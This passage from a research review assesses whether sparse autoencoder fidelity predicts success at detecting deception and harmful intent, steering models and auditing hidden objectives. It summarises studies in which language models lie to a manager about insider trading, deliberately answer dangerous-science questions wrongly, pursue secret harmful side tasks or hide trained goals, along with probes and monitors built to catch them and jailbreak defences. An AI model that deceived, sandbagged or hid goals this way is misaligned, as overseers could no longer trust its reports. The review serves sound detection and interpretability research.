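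The signal might have been spread over too many latents for a small probe, or the SAE might have lost part of it. To check, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. With w as the probe's weights, and the notation from the SAE's decoder,

w · x̂ = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + fₘ(w · dₘ)

A linear probe on the reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of the strengths of all the latents. It still did worse than a probe on the original activation, so the limit of 20 latents can't be the reason. The table shows the difference.

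| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on new prompts, familiar kinds | Loss on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses are presumably measured in AUROC. If so, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one rises from about 0.1% to about 5% on the new kinds of prompt.

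The reconstruction kept nearly everything the probe needed for familiar prompts, so a test on those alone would have missed the problem. For the Gemma Scope SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on new kinds of prompts as on familiar ones. The SAE may have preserved patterns that happen to separate the familiar prompts while losing part of what harmful prompts have in common. It may also reconstruct unusual prompts less accurately in general. Measuring reconstruction error separately on the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

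This is the most direct evidence that imperfect fidelity can harm detection, but it does not show that the SAE with the better fidelity score would lose less detection performance. Smith and colleagues compared their chat SAEs by probe performance and interpretability scores, not fidelity, and the table has only two SAEs. Even probe performance on familiar prompts would have ranked those two incorrectly for new kinds of prompts, because the fine-tuned SAE lost slightly more on familiar prompts but less on new kinds.

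The comparison may also be a little unfair to SAEs. The team inspected SAE latents and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, an accidental difference that any probe could exploit. They removed such differences before training, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too.

After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority and recommended that future work on SAEs focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The poor results with few latents support this advice, but the reconstruction test is partly evidence against it, because some of the remaining error clearly mattered for detection. The usual ways of reducing average error might not recover that part, since a reconstruction can lose a small signal with hardly any effect on the average.

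### Better probes from worse reconstructions

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found that whitening the activations lowers an SAE's fidelity but improves sparse probing. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. They subtract the average activation, rotate the result onto its principal components, and divide each component by its standard deviation. The SAE encodes and decodes these whitened activations. A final step reverses the whitening, so the training loss still measures squared error on the original scale.

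The researchers argue that correlations between directions make the correct features harder to learn. In a two-dimensional simulation with known features, the sparsest dictionaries were the closest to the true features only after whitening.

They then trained SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in 40 configurations, each with and without whitening, and tested them on SAEBench. The table gives the averages.

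| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Loss recovered | 98.0% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

For TopK, whitening more than tripled the shortfall in loss recovered, from 1.0% to 3.2%, though Sarawatula and Klindt describe the drops in fidelity as minor. A developer who chose by fidelity would have rejected whitening.

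The probing result is fairly solid. The gain of 0.055 is an average over many pairs, and it exceeds the 0.035 that Chanin calculated as the minimum reliable difference between two single tests. The result also appears with TopK, where both versions use the same number of active latents. The two ReLU versions share only a penalty weight, so their sparsity may differ. The SCR and TPP results deserve little weight, given Chanin's audit of those metrics. The 372% gain that Sarawatula and Klindt report for TPP with ReLU SAEs starts from a score of only 0.021.

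Part of the drop in variance explained could be an artifact of the measure. When Delisle and Tan evened out the variance of Qwen's activations, the total error rose while the error outside the dominant direction fell. Whitening may similarly reduce accuracy in a few high-variance directions while improving it elsewhere. But that would not explain the drop in loss recovered, which depends on the model's predictions rather than the variance of its activations.

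Whitening therefore moved reconstruction fidelity and accuracy in opposite directions, but it is only one change of method. Accuracy was also measured for a single latent on ordinary classification tasks, so whitening might not help a probe that combines hundreds of latents or a probe for deception.

Better fidelity can also leave probe accuracy almost unchanged. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes fine-tuning a ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M, which improved its reconstructions. Probes that used all 16,384 latents averaged 93.69% accuracy before fine-tuning and 93.71% after, and no task changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. The paper includes this result only to check that the better reconstructions had not harmed the latents. Probes on the full dictionary may have had little room to improve.

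### Linear probes for deception

Deception is harder to study than harmful intent because researchers need examples in which the model is actually deceptive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of short conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. In each pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a dishonest person in the other, and the same true statement follows. They left out the last five tokens of the statement, so that it could still end in a truth or a lie. Because the rest of the statement is identical in both conversations, a difference in its activations should reflect the instruction to deceive.

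They tested the probe on four sets of responses that Llama wrote itself. In one, Llama had traded shares on inside information about a merger and then reported the trade to its manager. In another, the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. In the third, Llama played roles that gave it an incentive to lie, and in the fourth, it deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous science.

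The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. But moving the probe two layers later reduced the share caught to nearly zero on both insider-trading sets, and the probe often flagged honest answers in situations where a lie would have been useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that the probes were not good enough as a robust defense.

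Smith and colleagues also tried SAE latents for the same model and report that the ordinary linear probes did better. Because the latents came from an existing SAE, this result counts against that SAE but doesn't show whether higher fidelity would have helped.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) tested the latents' labels with a game in which lying helps a player win. Models from every family tested lied in the game, but latents that automatic labeling had marked as being about deception rarely fired during these lies. In a separate insider-trading test, patterns across many unlabeled latents distinguished deceptive responses from compliant ones.

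Both results are preliminary, and the separation was seen in plots, not measured as a detection rate. If the separation holds up, the SAE had kept information about deception, and the failure came from the labels or the choice of latents. In a simpler example of a wrong label from Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989. Reconstruction fidelity doesn't depend on labels, so developers can't use it to detect wrong ones.

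### Benchmarks with different kinds of lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests whether a detector works on lies told for different reasons and about different things. Detectors that do well on one kind often fail on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses four of the benchmark's settings to compare original activations with SAE latents. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration from another dataset, using layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents.

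The table gives the AUROC of their logistic regression probes. For the last two columns, the researchers trained a new probe on half of each test setting and tested it on the other half. These probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive.

| Lie | Activations | SAE latents | Activations, trained on this setting | SAE latents, trained on this setting |
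|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes did about as well on the latents as on the activations. In three of the four settings, probes trained on other kinds of lies did no better than guessing on either one. Improving the SAE's fidelity would probably not help much here, because even the original activations were not enough. The main obstacle was that probes trained on one kind of lie did not generalize to others. The study used one SAE and no significance tests, so the small differences between latents and activations mean little.

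In the last setting, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous. Logistic regression trained on other data usually gave honest answers the higher deception score there, with an AUROC of 0.13–0.14 on Mistral-Small's activations. Probes trained on the setting itself reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain a strong signal.

A benchmark also needs proof that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for research do not meet this requirement, which makes earlier results, good and bad, difficult to interpret. They trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse when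 training had instilled the lying.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) had more success with much more training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. To monitor an AI agent, they insert a question after each of its actions, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

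On SHADE-Arena, where some agents have secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model monitor given the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 0.977 and used far more compute. Performance improved with more training data.

A further test shows that the probe's performance cannot be explained by the text alone. Two models trained to have different hidden goals give the same denial of having a particular goal, which is a lie from one model and true from the other. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues adopted a hidden-goal setting in which Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, so at least some of the earlier failures came from the probes and their training data.

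This method uses no SAE or reconstruction, so its success is not evidence for or against fidelity as a surrogate for usefulness. But it raises the standard an SAE has to meet. Most SAEs cover one layer, so matching the probe's input would take six of them. The training data is still mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning. Anthropic also points out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false.

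Researchers can now compare detectors directly. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector on a leaderboard modeled on Liars' Bench, according to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*. Running SAEs of varying fidelity through such a benchmark would be a much better test of whether fidelity predicts detection than another comparison of one SAE with one probe.

### SAEs trained on the relevant text

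Training an SAE on specialized text may be the most promising way to improve fidelity and detection together. A medical feature that is rare in web text may be common in medical text, which would make an SAE trained on medical text much more likely to learn a latent for it.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. At every L0 they tried, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size and recovered more of the model's loss. Their latents were also easier to interpret, with meanings such as "infectious mononucleosis" instead of common but uninformative words. Fidelity and interpretability improved together, but the researchers did not test detection of deception or harmful intent.

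There is some evidence that specialized training also helps detection. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study on detecting misuse of biology. Probes on raw activations were generally better in that study, but SAE probes could be competitive if the SAE had been trained on relevant data. In the Google DeepMind experiments, fine-tuning on chat data closed about half of the gap between probes with few latents and the ordinary linear probe. On new kinds of prompt, it also reduced the performance loss from using reconstructions by about a fifth.

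If this pattern holds, fidelity on the text a monitor will read could predict detection better than fidelity on general text does. To test that, researchers would have to train several SAEs with different amounts of deceptive text, measure their fidelity on held-out transcripts, and then run probes on new kinds of lies. One result suggests the gains from training on such text may be limited. When Smith and colleagues added the probes' own training prompts to the data for fine-tuning their SAEs, detection on new kinds of prompt did not improve significantly, however many times they repeated those prompts.

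## Does fidelity predict how well a model can be steered?

Steering can require less of an SAE than detection does, even though steering changes the activation instead of only reading it. The researcher needs a direction that produces the intended behavior, and an SAE that reconstructs most of the activation poorly may still contain one.

### Why one direction can be enough

The usual method adds the direction of a single latent to the activation:

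x′ = x + α × m × d

Here d is the latent's direction, m is the highest strength observed for that latent, and α is a steering factor the researcher chooses. If m is 40 for a cake latent, a factor of 0.5 adds 20 units along its direction. Because x is the original activation, not the reconstruction, everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

The same is true when a researcher steers with many latents at once. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, encode the activation, change the strengths of the chosen latents by fixed amounts Δ, decode the result and add back the SAE's error. If D(f) is the reconstruction from the strengths f, then

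x′ = D(f + Δ) + (x − D(f)) = x + Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₘdₘ

The reconstruction cancels out, whatever its quality. The sum on the right is the same for every token, so a developer can calculate it once and then run the model without the SAE. In tests on four models, the two methods gave the same results to within rounding error, but steering through the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the precomputed vector.

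An SAE can help steer a model even when its reconstructions lower the model's accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text label that fits it best. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, replacing CLIP's final activation with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 36.3%, while keeping the activation and adding a direction from the SAE raised accuracy to 58.1%.

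Fidelity could still matter indirectly, because training that lowers the error may also give the latents better directions, and because researchers often use the encoder to decide which latents to change. But lower error can also come from worse directions. For example, an SAE with too few active latents can reduce its error by learning mixtures of features. We therefore can't tell from the algebra whether SAEs with higher fidelity steer better.

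### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard benchmark for steering toward a concept. A language model acts as judge and rates each steered response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept appears (C), whether the response is on the topic of the user's instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

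score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. A response with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A fluent response about cake that ignores the user's question gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0 even though the ratings average 1.33. The rule suits steering because steering too weakly leaves the concept out, and steering too strongly ruins the rest of the response. Researchers therefore try several steering factors on some instructions, keep the best one, and measure the score on other instructions.

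None of the three ratings covers factual accuracy. Under its instructions, the judge bases the second rating only on the topic, so a fluent and relevant falsehood can get full marks. The score also doesn't show whether steering has damaged unrelated skills.

The benchmark's main finding is in its subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". This is a good reason to try a simpler method before an SAE, but it doesn't show whether an SAE with higher fidelity would have done better.

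### Choosing latents by what they do

One reply is that the benchmark used the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it. They find the tokens that each latent's direction most directly promotes. A latent has a high input score if it fires on text containing those tokens, and a high output score if amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce them.

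To calculate the output score, the researcher takes the highest probability among those tokens and multiplies it by a factor that is close to 1 when one of them ranks near the top of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this product when the latent is amplified. If amplifying the cake latent raises "cake" from 2,000th place with a probability of 0.01% to first place with 30%, the output score is about 0.3. A latent that fires on every mention of cake but doesn't change the next word would score about zero.

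Latents with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models and steered with one latent at a time.

Xu Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and proposed another rule, the change in token confidence. It compares the probability p of the model's most likely next token before and after amplifying a latent:

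change = −ln(p after) + ln(p before)

If p rises from 20% to 60%, the change is −1.10, and if p falls from 20% to 5%, it is +1.39. The rule selects latents with large changes in either direction, regardless of what the latents represent. The table gives average steering scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Choice of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
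| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing by output score raised the averages by 71–80% with the same SAEs, so fidelity can't explain the improvement. The second rule's averages in the table are 13–41% higher than the output score's. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% makes this gain look larger because it is the difference between the two rules' average gains over no selection, 127.6% for the second rule and 75.1% for the output score.

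Even this comparison may overstate how well the new rule works. Wang and colleagues formed several sets of latents with large changes, some containing only a handful, ran the steering test on each set and kept the best result for each SAE. Picking the best of several small sets would raise the score somewhat even if the rule were useless.

Other work also suggests that the way latents were selected limited how well SAEs could steer models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labeled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. But supervision needs labeled examples, which a developer could also use to build a steering direction without an SAE.

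Researchers still don't know how best to combine latents. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to compare latents on contrasting sets of examples and give each latent a weight. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked latents did not steadily improve steering under any ranking method it tested. Replacing the lower half of a selected set with random latents of similar rank sometimes improved the result.

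### Fidelity and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether fidelity predicts how well a model can be steered. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on the three models in the table above, using five designs and six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820). They then measured steering with 100 latents from each SAE.

They report Kendall's τ, which measures how often two metrics agree on which SAE in a pair is better, across every pair of SAEs. It is 1 if the metrics always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree half the time. The table includes fidelity figures from the paper's appendix.

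| Measures compared | τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered and steering | −0.243 | −0.377 to −0.112 |
| Variance explained and steering | −0.195 | −0.323 to −0.062 |
| Automated interpretability and steering | 0.298 | 0.159 to 0.419 |
| Automated interpretability and steering with selected latents | 0.082 | −0.056 to 0.224 |
| Loss recovered and automated interpretability | −0.433 | −0.539 to −0.322 |

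Better fidelity was associated with slightly worse steering. In about 62% of pairs, the SAE with the higher loss recovered was worse for steering.

But the pairs mix SAEs with very different L0, and allowing more active latents improves fidelity almost automatically. Suppose two designs explain 70% and 75% of the variance at an L0 of 50, with steering scores of 0.20 and 0.22. At an L0 of 320, they explain 85% and 90%, with scores of 0.12 and 0.14. The design with higher fidelity steers better at each L0. But when all four SAEs are compared with each other, the one with higher fidelity steers worse in four of the six pairs, which gives a τ of −0.33.

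Sparsity probably also explains the strong negative association between fidelity and interpretability, since latents in the sparser SAEs were generally easier to describe. The pairs also mix three language models, and neither fidelity nor steering scores are fully comparable between models. Wang and colleagues break down interpretability's association with steering by model, design and L0, but they don't do the same for fidelity. Their result is therefore a reason not to raise L0 to get better reconstructions for steering, though even this is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen found that high sparsity may not be crucial.

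The paper's averages for each design allow a rougher comparison at similar sparsity, because every design covered the same six target sparsity levels. The table shows these averages, averaged again over the three models.

| Design | No selection | Output score | Change in token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.289 | 0.444 |
| ReLU | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.346 |
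| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.280 |

Without selection, four of the designs rank in nearly the same order as they did for fidelity in SAEBench, with TopK and BatchTopK ahead of JumpReLU and Gated. ReLU had the worst fidelity in SAEBench but ranks in the middle here. This is the study's most favorable evidence for fidelity, but the differences are small, and the fidelity ranking comes from other SAEs. The match also disappears when the latents are chosen differently. TopK falls from first to third under one selection rule and to fourth under the other, although its fidelity stays the same, so no fidelity ranking could match all three columns.

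### Interpretability as an alternative

The automated interpretability score predicted steering better than fidelity did, with a τ of about 0.30, but part of that association comes from the test's design. The judge receives a latent's automatic description as the concept to look for. If the description is wrong, the interpretability score is low, and the steering score will probably be low too, even if the latent has a strong and useful effect.

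The association also depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 near 50 and −0.22 among those near 520. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

When Wang and colleagues used only latents selected by the change in token confidence, τ fell to 0.08. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the latents that matter most for control. Some of this drop could be noise, because a score based on the best of several small sets is less reliable than an average over 100 latents. The two confidence intervals also overlap.

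Results for individual latents support the researchers' conclusion better. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of latents changed the average score by −35% on Gemma-2-2B, +10% on Qwen-2.5-3B and −19% on Gemma-2-9B. One latent for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero. Another, described as "numerical values related to comparisons", had an interpretability score of only 0.50 but a steering score of 1.02. When the researchers amplified it, the model continued the words "I heard that" with muddled measurements, in which 2,000 feet became 2,500 meters. Evidently, a latent can get a high steering score in this study even when amplifying it produces useless text.

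Most of the concepts also had little to do with safety. The SAEs' training data included many research papers, and the sample descriptions are mostly about mathematics, chemistry and other technical subjects. Each SAE was tested on its own latents, so some SAEs may have scored better because their concepts were easier to work into an answer.

### Steering against jailbreaks

Assogba and colleagues tested steering as a way to make models resist jailbreaks. They compared the SAE latents on the words of each harmful request with and without jailbreak text around it, then used a statistical test to select the latents whose strength changed consistently. When the model is in use, their method shifts those latents back toward their values on the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

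The table compares this method with two simpler ones. The first adds a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompt. The second, which uses no SAE, subtracts the average activations on jailbreaks from those on plain requests and steers the model by adding the difference. Each cell gives safety and then utility, both out of 100. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the responses, and utility is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following and fluency. For the two steering methods, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered each utility test score by at most 10 points.

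| Model | No defense | Reminder | Steering without an SAE | SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

SAE steering was clearly safer than steering without an SAE on Llama and Qwen, slightly safer on the smaller Gemma, and about equally safe on the larger one. Its advantage was greater against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to the model's answers. When utility was allowed to fall by at most 25 points, safety scores against PAIR were 34–68 with the SAE and 18–48 without it. But the reminder achieved much of the benefit with almost no loss of utility, and on Llama it beat SAE steering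 on both safety and utility.

Assogba and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 13 of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs that differed in L0 and FVU. Neither measure was consistently related to the trade-off between safety and utility. The researchers concluded that such summary measures are not good proxies for steering quality, and that it matters more whether the SAE contains useful directions for the task.

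This is the most direct test of fidelity on a safety task. Its strengths are that the researchers measured FVU on their own data instead of general text and used resistance to real attacks as the outcome. But the 13 SAEs fall into three groups by language model and training data, with only a few in each. The researchers also plot the results without reporting a correlation or confidence interval, so a moderate association could easily go unnoticed. All the SAEs came from the same family, and their FVU differed mainly because their L0 did, so the test doesn't compare designs at the same L0.

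The selected latents also show why descriptions are a poor guide to choosing latents for steering. The top 25 for Llama included latents described as being about music artists and health-conscious drinks, along with one about free speech. The researchers found no discernible pattern in the second-ranked latent. Effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of latents combined into a single direction, so earlier tests with a handful may have underestimated SAEs.

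### When poor reconstruction does harm

The best case for fidelity comes from a method in which the reconstruction supplies the direction. Instead of choosing latents, Chatzoudis and colleagues amplify every latent that is active on an image. Let ε = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error and b the decoder's offset, which is close to the average activation. Before a final rescaling that keeps the activation's length unchanged, their method gives

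x′ = x + α(x − b) + αε

The term α(x − b) moves the image away from the average, which emphasizes whatever makes it distinctive. The term αε adds the SAE's error. Since FVU is the ratio of squared error to squared distance from the average, the error term is about √FVU times as long as the intended one. At an FVU of 0.21 it is 0.46 times as long. At 1.93 it is 1.39 times as long, so the error is larger than the intended change.

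The researchers trained one SAE on three image datasets combined and used it to steer two versions of CLIP. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | FVU | Smaller CLIP model | Larger CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | about 0.21 | +3.56 | +4.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (varied images) | about 0.44 | +3.09 | +2.75 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | about 1.93 | −2.95 | −5.84 |

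Three datasets can't establish a trend. However, an SAE trained only on the bird images raised accuracy on them by 0.93 and 1.08 points, so the dataset itself isn't what prevents steering. The shared SAE was also trained on bird images but reconstructed them badly, presumably because they were a small part of its training data and barely affected the average error.

Under the formula, perfect fidelity makes ε zero, so the method just moves the activation away from the average, which requires no SAE. The main comparison in Chatzoudis and colleagues' paper leaves out this simple baseline, so it isn't clear how much the SAE contributes.

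Their other results also suggest that steering depends on which features are selected. When they used the true labels of similar images to decide which features to strengthen, the gain on CIFAR-100 with the larger CLIP model rose from 4.12 to 21.44 points. A direction built from the original activations with the same labels gained 20.16 points, so most of this improvement came from the labels, not the SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe a gap between the features that matter for reconstruction and those that matter for the task.

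### Using FVU to decide when to steer

If high FVU signals harmful steering, a system can measure it for each image and leave the activation unchanged when FVU is too high. Chatzoudis and colleagues set the limit without labels, by taking a high percentile of the FVU values on training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They tested the shared SAE on six datasets it was not trained on. The table gives accuracy for the smaller CLIP model, with the limit at the 99th percentile.

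| Dataset | No steering | Steering every image | Steering below the limit | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.5% |
| Food101 | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.70% | 0.9% |
| Flower102 | 63.70% | 64.11% | 64.34% | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53% | 79.72% | 78.76% | 23.8% |

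The limit prevented losses of about six points on Aircraft and SUN. Across the six datasets, average accuracy was 55.2% without steering, 53.3% with steering on every image and 55.4% with the limit. Steering with the limit was therefore only 0.2 points better on average than not steering.

FVU was a poor guide to whether steering would help or harm. On Food101 and Caltech101, the FVU limit prevented steering on most images, even though steering them would have helped. On EuroSAT, where steering did slight harm, the limit allowed it on most images. A stricter limit at the 90th percentile still allowed steering on 54% of EuroSAT images and lowered accuracy to 30.39%, below the accuracy from steering all of them. High FVU seems to show that an image is unlike the SAE's training data, which makes steering risky but not always harmful.

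Two Tiny-ImageNet figures in the same experiment are also inconsistent. The loosest limit skipped only 0.66% of images, but accuracy was 1.09 points lower than with no limit. Skipping so few images can't lower accuracy that much, so the figures presumably come from different settings. The large effects on Aircraft and SUN are safer to rely on than differences of a point or less.

### Fidelity as a minimum standard

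These results fit the idea that fidelity can identify SAEs that are too poor to use but doesn't rank the rest. Assogba and colleagues found no consistent pattern among their 13 SAEs but would still expect extremely poor reconstruction to hurt steering. The claim that steering needs some minimum fidelity is weaker than surrogacy, because gains above that minimum may or may not improve steering.

The argument for a minimum fidelity is strongest when the reconstruction supplies the steering direction, as in the image experiments, because the error is larger than the intended push once FVU exceeds 1. When the direction is instead fixed and comes from chosen latents, the error cancels, and an SAE with very low average fidelity could still contain one excellent latent. Low fidelity then only suggests that the directions may be bad. They were bad in Chanin's shuffled decoder, described earlier,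 which ruined both the reconstruction and the score for editing facts.

Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs fit the idea only loosely. The version that explained the least variance was better for editing facts than one that explained more, so no single cutoff for explained variance would have correctly separated the more useful SAEs from the less useful ones.

Nobody has established the minimum fidelity that steering needs. In the experiment with the shared image SAE, steering helped on a dataset with an FVU of 0.44 and harmed on one with an FVU of 1.93, but no dataset fell between those values. A threshold from that experiment can't be applied directly to language models, where massive activations distort total FVU. For a useful minimum, FVU would have to be measured on text from the intended task, excluding the dominant direction that massive activations create. Finding that minimum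 would also require SAEs bad enough to fail, such as undertrained ones or ones trained on unrelated text, which researchers rarely publish or test.

A measure of each latent's effects is a more promising way to choose among SAEs that pass than an average over the whole dictionary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict whether a latent's effect will be stable across contexts, and how far it will spread to other parts of the model's computation, before anyone steers with it. The study covers ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, but it doesn't test every design on every model, so it can't isolate the effect of the design.

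## Does fidelity predict success in auditing for hidden objectives?

An audit succeeds when an investigator works out what a model is hiding, so a tool is useful only if it helps the investigator do that. With SAEs, it is hard to tell how much fidelity contributes, because the result also depends on the latents' labels and on which latents the investigator chooses to read. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, make this easier to study. They describe an activation in ordinary sentences, and their main stage of training rewards only fidelity, apart from a constraint that keeps the sentences readable.

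### How an NLA works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbalizer writes an explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that explanation alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair in two stages.

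The first stage is a warm start, needed because a fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when its prompt contains an activation in place of a word. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 texts cut off at random points and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. This typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3–0.4.

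The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and the ones that earn higher rewards become more likely. Each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes several explanations of it.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a reconstruction ĥ.
3. Each explanation earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbalizer's weights shift toward explanations with higher rewards.
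4. The reconstructor's weights shift to reduce the same error.

Both vectors have length 1, so the squared error is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The reward depends only on that angle, not on whether the explanation is true or even makes sense. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled even though FVE rose. A penalty for departing too far from the warm-start verbalizer keeps the text readable.

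### What improved as fidelity rose

Reinforcement learning raised FVE to 0.6–0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations to test whether the explanations also became more informative. In each, they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it, and a grader tried to recover this information from the explanation. Scores on all five rose during training for each of three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

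The writing in the explanations got steadily worse, and the rate of false claims about the text remained substantial and roughly constant. For example, an explanation might name a particular Korean king when the text mentioned only his dynasty.

The rising scores come from checkpoints of the same training runs, so the association is within a single method. Across models, the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because they chose each NLA's settings and training budget to suit its target model and did not intend a controlled comparison. Opus 4.6 is also the most capable of the three models, so a copy of it presumably writes better descriptions.

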